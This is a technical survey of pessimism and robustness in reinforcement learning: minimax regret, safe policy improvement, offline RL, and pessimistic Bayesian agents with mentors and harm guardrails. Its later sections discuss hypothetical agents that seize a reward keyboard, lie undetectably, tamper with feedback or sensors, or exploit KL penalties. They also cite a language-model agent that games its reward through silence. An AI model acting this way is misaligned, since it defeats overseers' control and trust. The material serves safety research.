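*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the regret criterion to uncertain rewards. It traces the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

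In the original two-action example, the familiar action has an expected reward between 5 and 6, and the unfamiliar one between 3 and 9. An agent that picks the familiar action may miss out on up to $9-5=4$, and one that picks the unfamiliar action on up to $6-3=3$. Minimax regret therefore favours the unfamiliar action, whereas worst-case planning favours the familiar one.

Randomising lowers the maximum regret further. If the agent takes the unfamiliar action with probability $x$, its regret is $4(1-x)$ when that action is at its best and the familiar one at its worst, and $3x$ in the reverse case. The two are equal at $x=4/7$, where the regret is $12/7$, or about 1.7. Randomising doesn't raise the worst-case value here, but it reduces regret because an action causes regret only when the other would have given a higher return.

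*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) proves that minimax regret equals the lowest average regret a Bayesian agent can achieve under the least favourable prior. The result covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and requires regret to be bounded and to vary continuously over a compact set of environments. In the example, the least favourable prior gives probability $3/7$ to the kernel with payoffs of 5 and 9 and $4/7$ to the one with payoffs of 6 and 3. Either action then has an average payoff of 5.57. An agent that knew the kernel would average 7.29, so the Bayesian agent's average regret is 1.71, the same as the minimax regret.

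The randomised policy has lower regret, but its worst-case value is 3.9, compared with 5 for always taking the familiar action. Regret is therefore the wrong criterion for an agent that must earn at least 5 to stay in business.

### The cost of computing regret

Sa-rectangular sets make worst-case planning easy, but they don't make regret easy to minimise, because regret compares two policies under the same kernel. A transition distribution that lowers the return of the agent's policy may lower the return of the better-informed alternative just as much.

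Engelen and colleagues study the simplest version of the problem, which is to find the largest difference in return between two given policies. If the policies never use the same uncertain state-action pair, the transition probabilities can be chosen separately for each policy, and the problem takes polynomial time. Otherwise it is coNP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and no state can recur, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

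When states can recur, the worst kernel may not lie at a corner of the set. In one of their examples, the first action leads with unknown probability $x$ to a junction and otherwise to a goal worth 2. From the junction, one policy returns to the start and the other gets nothing. With $\gamma=0.5$, the policies are worth $\frac{1-x}{1-x/4}$ and $1-x$. The difference is zero at both corners, $x=0$ and $x=1$, but reaches $7-4\sqrt3$, about 0.07, at $x=4-2\sqrt3$. Checking only the corners would therefore make the policies appear equally good.

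Finding the policy with the least regret is at least as hard in general. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that the problem is NP-hard for a finite list of MDPs if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. Their algorithm, KAPS, searches through groups of policies and discards any group whose lowest possible regret is above the lowest regret found so far. It matched existing methods in solution quality and much more often proved its answer optimal.

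Faster methods are approximate. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) found that an earlier approximation, which adds up one-step regrets, often produced policies with high minimax regret. It presented its own method as exact when the uncertainties in different states are independent, but Rigter later withdrew that claim.

### Objections to regret, and sets of policies

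Decision theorists object that, under minimax regret, adding an option the agent doesn't take can change its choice between two others. Suppose the example has a third action, with a success probability anywhere between 0 and 0.9, and the agent picks a single action without randomising. The largest regrets are now 4 for the familiar action, 6 for the unfamiliar one and 9 for the new one. The agent switches from the unfamiliar action to the familiar one, although neither has changed.

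Engelen and colleagues object instead that a minimax-regret policy depending only on the current state remains a compromise between environments even after observations have shown which one the agent is in. The 2020 paper defends a fixed policy for areas such as medicine, where regulators need to examine it before anyone uses it.

Preparing a few policies in advance can meet both concerns. Engelen and colleagues give the example of an actuator with an unknown slip $p$ between 0 and 1, which succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$ when calibrated to $c$. The best single setting is 1/2, with a regret of 1/4. Preparing the settings 0, 1/2 and 1 cuts the regret to 1/16, and five evenly spaced settings cut it to 1/64.

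These figures assume the agent uses the best setting on its list. In Engelen and colleagues' method, the agent has to find that setting by trial and error after deployment, and the figures leave out the performance it loses while searching. Lutz and colleagues avoid this loss by assuming the agent learns the environment just before it starts, as when a rescue team surveys a disaster area and then picks one of the plans it has practised. On all their test problems, going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret, often to nearly zero.

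### Improving on a baseline policy

Regret compares the agent with a rival that knows the true kernel. A hospital or a company usually has a more modest question: is a new policy better than the one it already uses? In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) replace the rival with this existing *baseline policy* $\pi_B$ and look for the largest improvement that holds under every kernel:

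$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \big[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_B,P)\big].$$

The baseline policy scores zero under this criterion, so the solution never does worse than the baseline if the true kernel is in the set. The criterion never recommends a change in the earlier two-action example. It is more useful when there are many states, because the agent can change the policy in some states and keep the baseline in others.

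The formula evaluates both policies under the same kernel. A more common test accepts a new policy only if its worst case beats the baseline's best case. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow show that this test can reject a policy that is better under every kernel. In their example, the agent makes a first choice with known rewards and then reaches a state worth +10 or −10, depending on the kernel. The new policy earns 1 on the first choice, the baseline earns 0, and they act identically afterwards. The new policy is therefore better by 1 whichever kernel is true, but it fails the test because its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is +10. If the uncertainty is large, the baseline also fails the test when compared with itself.

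The best policy may have to randomise. In another of their examples, one change to the baseline gains 1 under the first of two kernels and nothing under the second, while another change gains nothing under the first and 1 under the second. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but flipping a coin to choose between them gains one half on average under both kernels.

Solving the problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst kernel for a given policy. Engelen and colleagues note that the 2016 proof of the second result relied on a restrictive condition on the policies, and they give a proof without it. If the transitions under the baseline's actions are known exactly, the baseline's return is constant, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow's practical algorithm assumes this, which is reasonable when the data come from running the baseline for a long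 time.

The experiments used a grid that models customers using a website and a battery used to buy and sell electricity at uncertain prices. With few samples, the algorithm improved on the baseline more than standard robust planning did, while planning with the nominal model could produce a policy much worse than the baseline. But the algorithm assumes that the transition probabilities are known for every action the baseline takes. If the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, the algorithm therefore treats the whole kernel as known and reduces to planning with the nominal model.

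### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) raise that objection in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* and propose a simpler method, SPIBB. If a state-action pair occurs fewer than $N$ times in the data, where $N$ is a chosen threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

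Suppose that in some state the baseline takes actions a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain them 40, 25 and 2 times. With a threshold of 10, c keeps its probability of 0.2, and the better of a and b gets the remaining 0.8. A variant lets the agent take rarely observed actions less often than the baseline but not more often, so it would drop c if c looked worse than a or b.

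The rule works because the new policy departs from the baseline only between actions whose results are well documented. For $S$ states, $K$ actions and returns of at most $V_{\max}$ in size, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\pi,P^*)-R(\pi_B,P^*)\ \ge\ \big[R(\pi,\hat P)-R(\pi_B,\hat P)\big]-\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac2N\log\frac{2SK\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

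The true improvement is therefore at least the improvement in the estimated model minus an error margin that depends on the threshold rather than on the least-observed pair in the data. The variant has no such guarantee.

Their first test was a grid of 25 cells with a reward of 1 at the far corner. A move went in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. In each of 100,000 runs, they generated a new dataset, trained a policy with each method and measured its true return. They compared the methods by average return over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent.

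Planning with the nominal model improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were disastrous, sometimes even with very large datasets. Some actions appeared only once or twice in the data because the baseline rarely took them, so a lucky result could make them look excellent. The robust MDP did even worse on average. Its policies avoided uncertainty by staying in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal, which is a clear example of the over-caution objection.

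The variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst runs. Its main competitor, RaMDP, subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ from the reward of an action observed $n$ times. RaMDP performed just as well on average, but it had some catastrophic runs on small datasets and was very sensitive to the penalty coefficient. It did very well with a coefficient of 0.003, but it behaved like the nominal planner at 0.002 and began to avoid the goal at 0.004, as the robust MDP had.

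In a second test, Laroche and colleagues generated random MDPs with 50 states and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were approximately safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs. When the baseline was poor, almost any change was an improvement, so the nominal planner was also safe, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. They also combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter, using 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions. Over 300 runs, the standard network did much worse than the baseline on average. With a threshold of 8 or more, the SPIBB version beat the baseline both on average and in the worst tenth of runs.

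SPIBB requires the baseline's action probabilities, which may not be available if people made the decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the frequency of each action in the data. In their experiments, using these estimates reduced performance only slightly, but it adds another term to the margin for error. For a task the size of the 25-cell grid, that term alone falls below 0.1 only after about 25 million recorded trajectories.

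### How much data the guarantees need

The thresholds that worked in these experiments are far too low for the theorem to give a useful bound. With $N=20$ in the 25-cell grid and 95 per cent confidence, the margin for error is about 128, although no return can exceed 1. The experiments are good evidence that SPIBB is safe on these tasks, but its safety there doesn't follow from the theorem.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, examined this problem on Wet Chicken, a test task with 25 states and 5 actions. A boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, and starts again if it goes over. The baseline policy is worth 29.8 and the optimal policy 43.1. To guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that SPIBB loses at most 8, the formula requires about 2.07 million observations of each state-action pair where the policy may change.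 (Scholl and colleagues give 1.83 million, which is the figure for $\delta=0.95$ instead of 0.05.) The threshold that performed best in their experiments was 7 observations.

They also found a mistake in the safety proof for Soft-SPIBB, a successor that allows small changes for poorly observed actions and larger ones for well-observed actions. The proof assumes that the error bound at the next state-action pair is, on average, less than $1/\gamma$ times the current one. Suppose a state leads to $n$ final states with equal probability. The data from the first state are then divided among the final states, so their average error bound is at least $\sqrt n$ times as large. For any discount factor above 0.71, two final states are enough to violate the assumption.

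Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the returns observed in the data. They compared it with DUIPI, an older method that subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value. The baseline had a value of 29.5, and they ran each method 10,000 times.

| Recorded steps | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, worst 1% of runs | Its guaranteed value | DUIPI, worst 1% of runs | Its guaranteed value |
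|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

No run fell below its guaranteed value. But even with a million steps from a 25-state task, the repaired method guaranteed only 21.5, well below the baseline. DUIPI's guarantee was much tighter, but it assumes that value errors are normally distributed and ignores correlations between them.

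### Pessimistic learning from a fixed dataset

DUIPI and RaMDP belong to a larger family of methods for offline reinforcement learning, which uses only a fixed dataset. Optimism helps an agent that can explore, but an offline agent cannot gather the data that would correct an overrated action before deployment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from every value:

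$$\hat Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\hat V(s')\big]-b(s,a).$$

The penalty $b(s,a)$ shrinks as the data for $(s,a)$ grow. If it is large enough to cover the estimation error, $\hat Q$ is a *lower confidence bound*, meaning that the true value is above it with high probability. Worst-case planning over an $L_1$ ball has a similar effect, since the worst transition probabilities in the ball can lower an action's value by an amount that also shrinks with more data.

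A choice between three actions shows the effect of pessimism. Suppose the data contain 1,000 attempts at action A with a success rate of 0.60, 100 attempts at B with a rate of 0.62, and two attempts at C that both succeeded. An agent that compares only the observed success rates picks C. With Hoeffding intervals at 95 per cent confidence for each action, the lower limits are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.04, so a pessimistic agent picks A.

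If all the intervals hold, the agent's loss has a simple bound. Let $\hat\mu_a$ be the estimate for action $a$, $b_a$ the half-width of its interval and $\mu_a$ its true success rate. If the agent picks $\hat a$, then for any other action $a$,

$$\mu_{\hat a}\ \ge\ \hat\mu_{\hat a}-b_{\hat a}\ \ge\ \hat\mu_a-b_a\ \ge\ \mu_a-2b_a.$$

If B is the best action, the agent loses at most $2\times0.136=0.27$. The bound depends on how well the data cover B but not on how well they cover C. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the general result. A pessimistic agent can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, whereas guarantees without pessimism require data that cover every policy the agent might consider. If the data barely cover the best policy, the bound gives only a weak guarantee.

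Large problems rarely have usable counts, so practical methods use substitutes. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, describes two. Clipped double Q-learning trains two networks to estimate values and uses the lower estimate. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training objective that keeps the estimated values low.

RAMBO, the adversarially trained method from Rigter's 2022 thesis, instead builds pessimism into the learned model, which plays the role of nature. Training alternates between improving the policy inside the model and adjusting the model to lower the policy's value, while keeping the model consistent with the data. Later methods score higher. On 12 standard tasks in which simulated robots learn to move, RAMBO averages 68.9 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, and VIPO, a newer method that also penalises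 uncertainty, averages 83.6.

### Is explicit pessimism necessary?

In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than how it varies between situations. Subtracting the same number from every action's value does not change which action looks best, but subtracting different amounts can. Data that cover some situations better than others produce such uneven penalties.

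Weltevrede and colleagues study agents that have to generalise to new situations related to the training ones by a symmetry, such as a rotation. They prove that pessimism of any size is harmless if it respects the symmetry and the best action's value stays far enough above the others. In some problems, much milder pessimism that breaks the symmetry makes the agent fail. The proofs assume infinitely wide neural networks and a policy that is already optimal in the training situations. The researchers also tested ordinary networks on a simulated robot arm, training it in four positions and testing it in others. The arm stayed close to optimal with symmetric penalties, even when they were ten times the highest possible return, but did worse as asymmetric penalties grew.

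Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline agents need a penalty for uncertainty. Their motivating example has two actions. The first succeeds half the time, and the dataset contains no attempts at the second. An agent with a large enough penalty takes the first action in all 100 rounds of the test, even if the second is better. A Bayesian agent that maximises its average return over the possible success rates tries the second action a few times and then settles on the better one. It loses slightly if the second action is worse and gains a lot if it is better. The over-caution objection is therefore partly about learning, since an agent with a fixed pessimistic choice never runs the small experiments that would show whether pessimism was justified.

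Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to larger problems. It trains 100 models on the data, treats them as equally likely, and trains a policy with memory so that the policy can work out during deployment which model fits best. Each simulated run uses a single model and continues until the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the dataset. These runs often last hundreds of steps. Shorter runs gave much worse results because the agent relied more on its inflated estimates of later rewards.

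Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The table compares its average scores with those of the best competing method or, in the last two rows, the best competing method that also learns a model.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Locomotion (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

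NEUBAY had the best average on 7 of the 33 datasets, although only three of these leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, 5 of the 11 with low quality, and only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. So an agent can often do without an explicit penalty, but pessimistic methods still tend to do better when the data cover little beyond the behaviour of a fairly good policy.

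Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gave similar results. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, a small penalty left the average score at about 80, and the largest lowered it to 57. On one of these tasks, however, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The right amount of pessimism thus depends on the dataset, and the usual way to find it is to try several settings in the real environment. Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's other settings this way, as is common, but an agent that has only a fixed dataset cannot.

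## Pessimistic Bayesian agents

An agent whose first serious mistake could be permanent cannot find the right amount of pessimism by trial and error. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this situation. It takes its uncertainty set from a Bayesian posterior, plans against the worst case in that set, and can defer any decision to a *mentor*, a human or a policy already known to be safe. The environment never restarts and is more general than an MDP, because its behaviour may depend on the entire history of actions, observations and rewards.

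### How the agent chooses

A *world-model* gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. The agent starts with a countable list of world-models, gives each a positive prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every time step it does the following:

1. Take the world-models in order of posterior weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds $\beta$. This number, between 0 and 1, sets the agent's pessimism.
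2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value over this top set.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from the agent's posteriors, and compute what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. Defer to the mentor for one step if this figure exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, take the policy's next action.

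Suppose the agent is considering two plans, with rewards between 0 and 1 and values normalised to the same range:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of routine plan | Value of novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With $\beta=0.8$, the top set is A and B, and the agent prefers the novel plan, by 0.8 to 0.5. With $\beta=0.9$, C joins the set and the agent prefers the routine plan, by 0.5 to 0. An agent that averages over all four models chooses the novel plan, by about 0.79 to 0.50. If the draw in step 3 gives the mentor a value of 0.7 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent with $\beta=0.9$ defers with probability 0.1.

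Like other lists of candidate models, the top set is not rectangular, but the pseudocode in Cohen and Hutter's appendix takes a new minimum over the set at every step of the plan. Because the minimising model can then change partway through the plan, the computed value can be lower than the defined value.

### Why it avoids unprecedented events

An event $E$ is a set of histories that end with an action, such as all those after which everyone is probably about to die. The designers don't have to write $E$ down, but they need a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise. The agent's list must contain every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory. The true environment $\mu$ must be among them, and the limits must leave room for a program that also checks for $E$ at every step. Then the probability that the agent never makes $E$ happen for the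 first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is a positive constant that is usually smaller for more complex events. The mentor may still cause $E$.

The proof uses a second world-model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to the true model $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. Before $E$ happens, both models predict the same observations, so the weight of $\mu_E$ stays at $c_E$ times that of $\mu$. The probability that the weight of $\mu$ ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$, so with high probability the weight of $\mu_E$ stays above $1-\beta$. The models outside the top set have a total weight below $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ must be in the set. Any policy whose next action causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either picks another policy or defers.

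This step relies on the agent choosing only among deterministic policies. A stochastic policy that caused $E$ with probability 0.01 could have a positive value under $\mu_E$, so the agent might choose it.

The theorem covers only actions that cause $E$ immediately. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) points out that "taking an action that will eventually cause $E$" is itself an event, but may take more computation to recognise. The guarantee also no longer holds once $E$ has happened.

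The required pessimism is extreme. Suppose that $w(\mu)=0.5$, that each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight, and that checking for $E$ adds 20 bits to the program. Then $c_E$ is about one in a million, and keeping the failure probability below 1 per cent requires $1-\beta$ to be about 5 in a billion.

### Why it keeps up with its mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy eventually exceeds that of the mentor's or comes within any chosen margin of it, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. This requires the mentor's policy to be on the agent's list of mentor-models. Actual rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, so that the worst-case value is zero only finitely often.

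Suppose the mentor's policy remained better by a fixed margin at infinitely many time steps. The random draws would keep favouring the mentor, so for any $k$ the agent would repeatedly defer for $k$ steps in a row. This experience would make all models in the top set accurate about the results of $k$ steps of the mentor's behaviour. Because the agent's policy already has the highest worst-case value, the mentor's advantage would have to come from rewards after those $k$ steps, which are worth at most $\gamma^k$ in total. With $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is below 0.01 after 459 steps. As $k$ grows, it falls below any fixed margin, which contradicts the assumption.

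The theorem gives no rate, so the agent may need the mentor for a very long time. It also compares the two policies from wherever the agent has ended up, which may be a worse position than the mentor would have reached alone.

The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of 0.5. For any $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half.

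### A simpler successor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the minimum over models with an ordinary Bayesian average. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. The agent defers to a mentor whenever the best average value it can expect is $-1$ or less. If an action leads to $-L$ forever with probability $p$, its value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $L$ equal to one million, a probability of two in a million is enough to bring the action's value below $-1$. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, less and less often.

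Over the first $T$ steps, the number of times this agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows hardly faster than $T^{2/3}$. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one holds with certainty and does not depend on $w(\mu)$.

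A larger $L$ makes the agent defer more. The expected number of steps at which it defers out of caution is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$. For $L$ of one million, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w(\mu)=0.001$, the bound is about 690 million steps.

### Do the premises hold?

Cohen and Hutter consider it innocuous to assume that the truth is on the list if the list contains every computable environment. But no computer can work with that list, and a shorter one may leave the truth out. In that case $w(\mu)=0$ and the 2020 bound guarantees nothing. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, make the same assumption about a human demonstrator and concede that it is often infeasible. They think it plausible that a good approximation on the list would be enough, but leave this unproved. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety proof does not use the assumption, although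 their performance proof does. It relies instead on a prior that no computer can calculate exactly. (Infra-Bayesian agents drop realizability altogether.)

The theorems place no limit on what the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter argue that a mentor is easier to trust than an overseer with a veto, because a mentor only has to avoid causing a catastrophe, whereas an overseer has to recognise one in someone else's plan. Ebtekar and Cohen raise two difficulties. A mentor takes over in situations that other policies created, where safe behaviour may be harder. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its safeguards and that the mentor may be unable to stop.

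Exact computation is infeasible, because Cohen and Hutter's pseudocode lists every history up to its planning horizon. With two actions, two possible rewards, nothing else to observe and $\gamma=0.99$, planning to within 0.01 means listing about $10^{276}$ histories. Cohen and Hutter expect better methods for approximate Bayesian reasoning to help, but Cohen warns in the post that approximations could invalidate the safety results. In the thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), Cohen works on one part of the problem, a faster way to quantify uncertainty with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model for unknown functions.

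The most serious doubt is whether a sufficiently pessimistic agent would do anything useful. If $\beta$ is high enough to block a catastrophe that takes 20 bits to describe, the top set also contains a doubting model for every other equally complex new event, including harmless and beneficial ones. Cohen writes in the post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. Rohin Shah feared, in a comment on the post, that the agent might always defer.

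The performance theorem partly addresses this, since the agent defers less and less for any $\beta$ below 1. Cohen and Hutter also argue that an agent with $\beta=0.99$ should outperform people, because people often fail to exploit patterns that their observations make 99 per cent certain. But the safety theorem can require a $\beta$ much closer to 1, and the argument doesn't show that such an agent would still have an advantage over people.

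Cohen thinks that a much lower $\beta$ might be enough to prevent one particular disaster. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about its reward: that it depends on how satisfied the operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Under the second hypothesis, the best plan is to seize the keyboard. If both hypotheses are in the top set, the first gives this plan a low value, so the agent keeps the operators satisfied and they press the right keys. $\beta$ only has to be high enough for the top set to include the first hypothesis.

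### Honesty and tampering with feedback

Cohen develops this idea in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. An adversary replaces the minimum over models, and the agent trains inside the adversary's world-model, much as in Rigter's RAMBO. This world-model must predict past observations and rewards almost as well as the best model, and allowing more prediction error makes the agent more pessimistic.

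The argument about lying assumes training data in which every lie received the lowest possible return. Two models fit this data, one in which all lies are punished and one in which only the lies that people detect are punished. The second may well be more probable, and an ordinary agent that believed it would learn to lie undetectably. But the adversary can choose the first, so the pessimistic agent is punished even for lies too subtle for any human to notice. The agent can try such lies during training, so they are within the range of situations it has trained on.

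The same reasoning applies to tampering with feedback. If every tampering attempt in the data was punished, one model predicts punishment for all tampering and another only for unsuccessful tampering, and the adversary picks the first.

Both arguments depend on data in which lies were not rewarded. If some lies went unnoticed and earned a reward, the model in which all lies are punished mispredicts those rewards, and enough such errors will put it outside the adversary's allowance. Cohen considers suitable data easy to provide. That is more plausible for staged examples than for long records of real conversations, where nobody can be sure that every lie was caught.

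Cohen concedes that the agent cannot act if the adversary finds a plausible way for every action to end badly. More data can rule out some of these scenarios, and a mentor can show that some courses of action are fine. The agent could also be pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is now telling a lie, and neutral about others, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Cohen adds that an agent too cautious to be useful would at least fail gracefully.

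### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a *base policy*, a model trained only to predict. The penalty is meant to rule out behaviour that people would never show. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that the penalty can fail to do so when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator of trusted humans.

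The penalty measures a policy's divergence from the imitator, not from the humans. Suppose the humans would never press a certain button, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives pressing it a probability of 0.001. A policy that always presses the button has an infinite divergence from the humans but a divergence of only $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, from the imitator.

The main theorem uses a construction like $\mu_E$, but here uncertainty makes the agent less safe. For every model of the humans, the imitator's list contains another that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ and then predicts nearly reward-maximising behaviour. If describing this change takes $\Delta$ bits, the second model has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first, and no data from before $E$ can distinguish them. After $E$, the agent can switch to nearly reward-maximising behaviour while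 adding at most $\Delta$ bits of divergence in total, even if the humans would never behave that way. This is dangerous if the reward only imperfectly represents what the designers want.

More training data helps very little. As the data comes to include more simple events, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases, but more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

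Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with an agent built on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With a divergence budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. With a budget of 10, it did this less consistently. A budget of 10 is enough for the agent to do routinely what the base model does in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a student with repeated silence even that often. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts above those of the agent with the larger budget in 89 per cent of comparisons.

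The experiment confirms that an optimiser can amplify simple behaviour to which the imitator assigns low probability, but not that reward-maximising policies are simple in general, because silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward.

Their remedy is the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human demonstrator assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.1. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates the probability that the demonstrator takes an action, so limiting an agent's divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator.

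Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help have a finite expected sum. In a simulated travel agency with 531,441 possible demonstrators, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The theorem's bound is far looser, limiting the sum of cubes in this example only to about $2\times10^{50}$ if every demonstrator starts with equal weight. Nobody has yet found a tractable version for language models. An agent tied to human-like behaviour may also give up some of its potential to outperform people.

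### Bounding the probability of harm

In the designs so far, pessimism shapes the agent's own choices. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) put pessimism in a separate guardrail, which blocks an action if its probability of harm could exceed a threshold. The probability of harm under the true theory of the world, $\tau^*$, is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it.

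A theory counts as plausible if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of all theories that rank as high or higher, itself included. Let $\mathcal T_\alpha$ be the set of plausible theories. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every proposed action $x$,

$$\Pr[\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*]\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in\mathcal T_\alpha}\Pr[\text{harm}\mid x,\tau].$$

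This again holds because the weight of the true theory rarely falls close to zero, so the true theory usually stays in the set. Suppose four theories have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and give an action a probability of harm of 0.001, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9. With $\alpha=0.05$, the first three are plausible, and the bound is the highest probability of harm among them, 0.3. The weighted average over all four is 0.046, so with a threshold of 0.1, a guardrail based on the average would allow the action and one based on the bound would block it.

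A simpler rule is to use the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. This works if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and there is enough data. But nobody knows in advance how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions in which an unusually high reward causes an explosion. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guarantee with $\delta=0.05$ requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. It blocked very little when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the average. A loose threshold is unsafe even with a perfect estimate, because 25 actions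 that each carry a 10 per cent risk lead to an explosion 93 per cent of the time.

The method can also discourage tampering with sensors. One theory may define harm by what actually happens and another by what the sensors record. While the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so both are likely to remain plausible if $\alpha$ is small enough. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the initial attempt to tamper.

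Overcaution is still an open problem with this approach, because some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful and still fit the data, however much is collected. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to show which actions are safe. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

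## Infra-Bayesian agents

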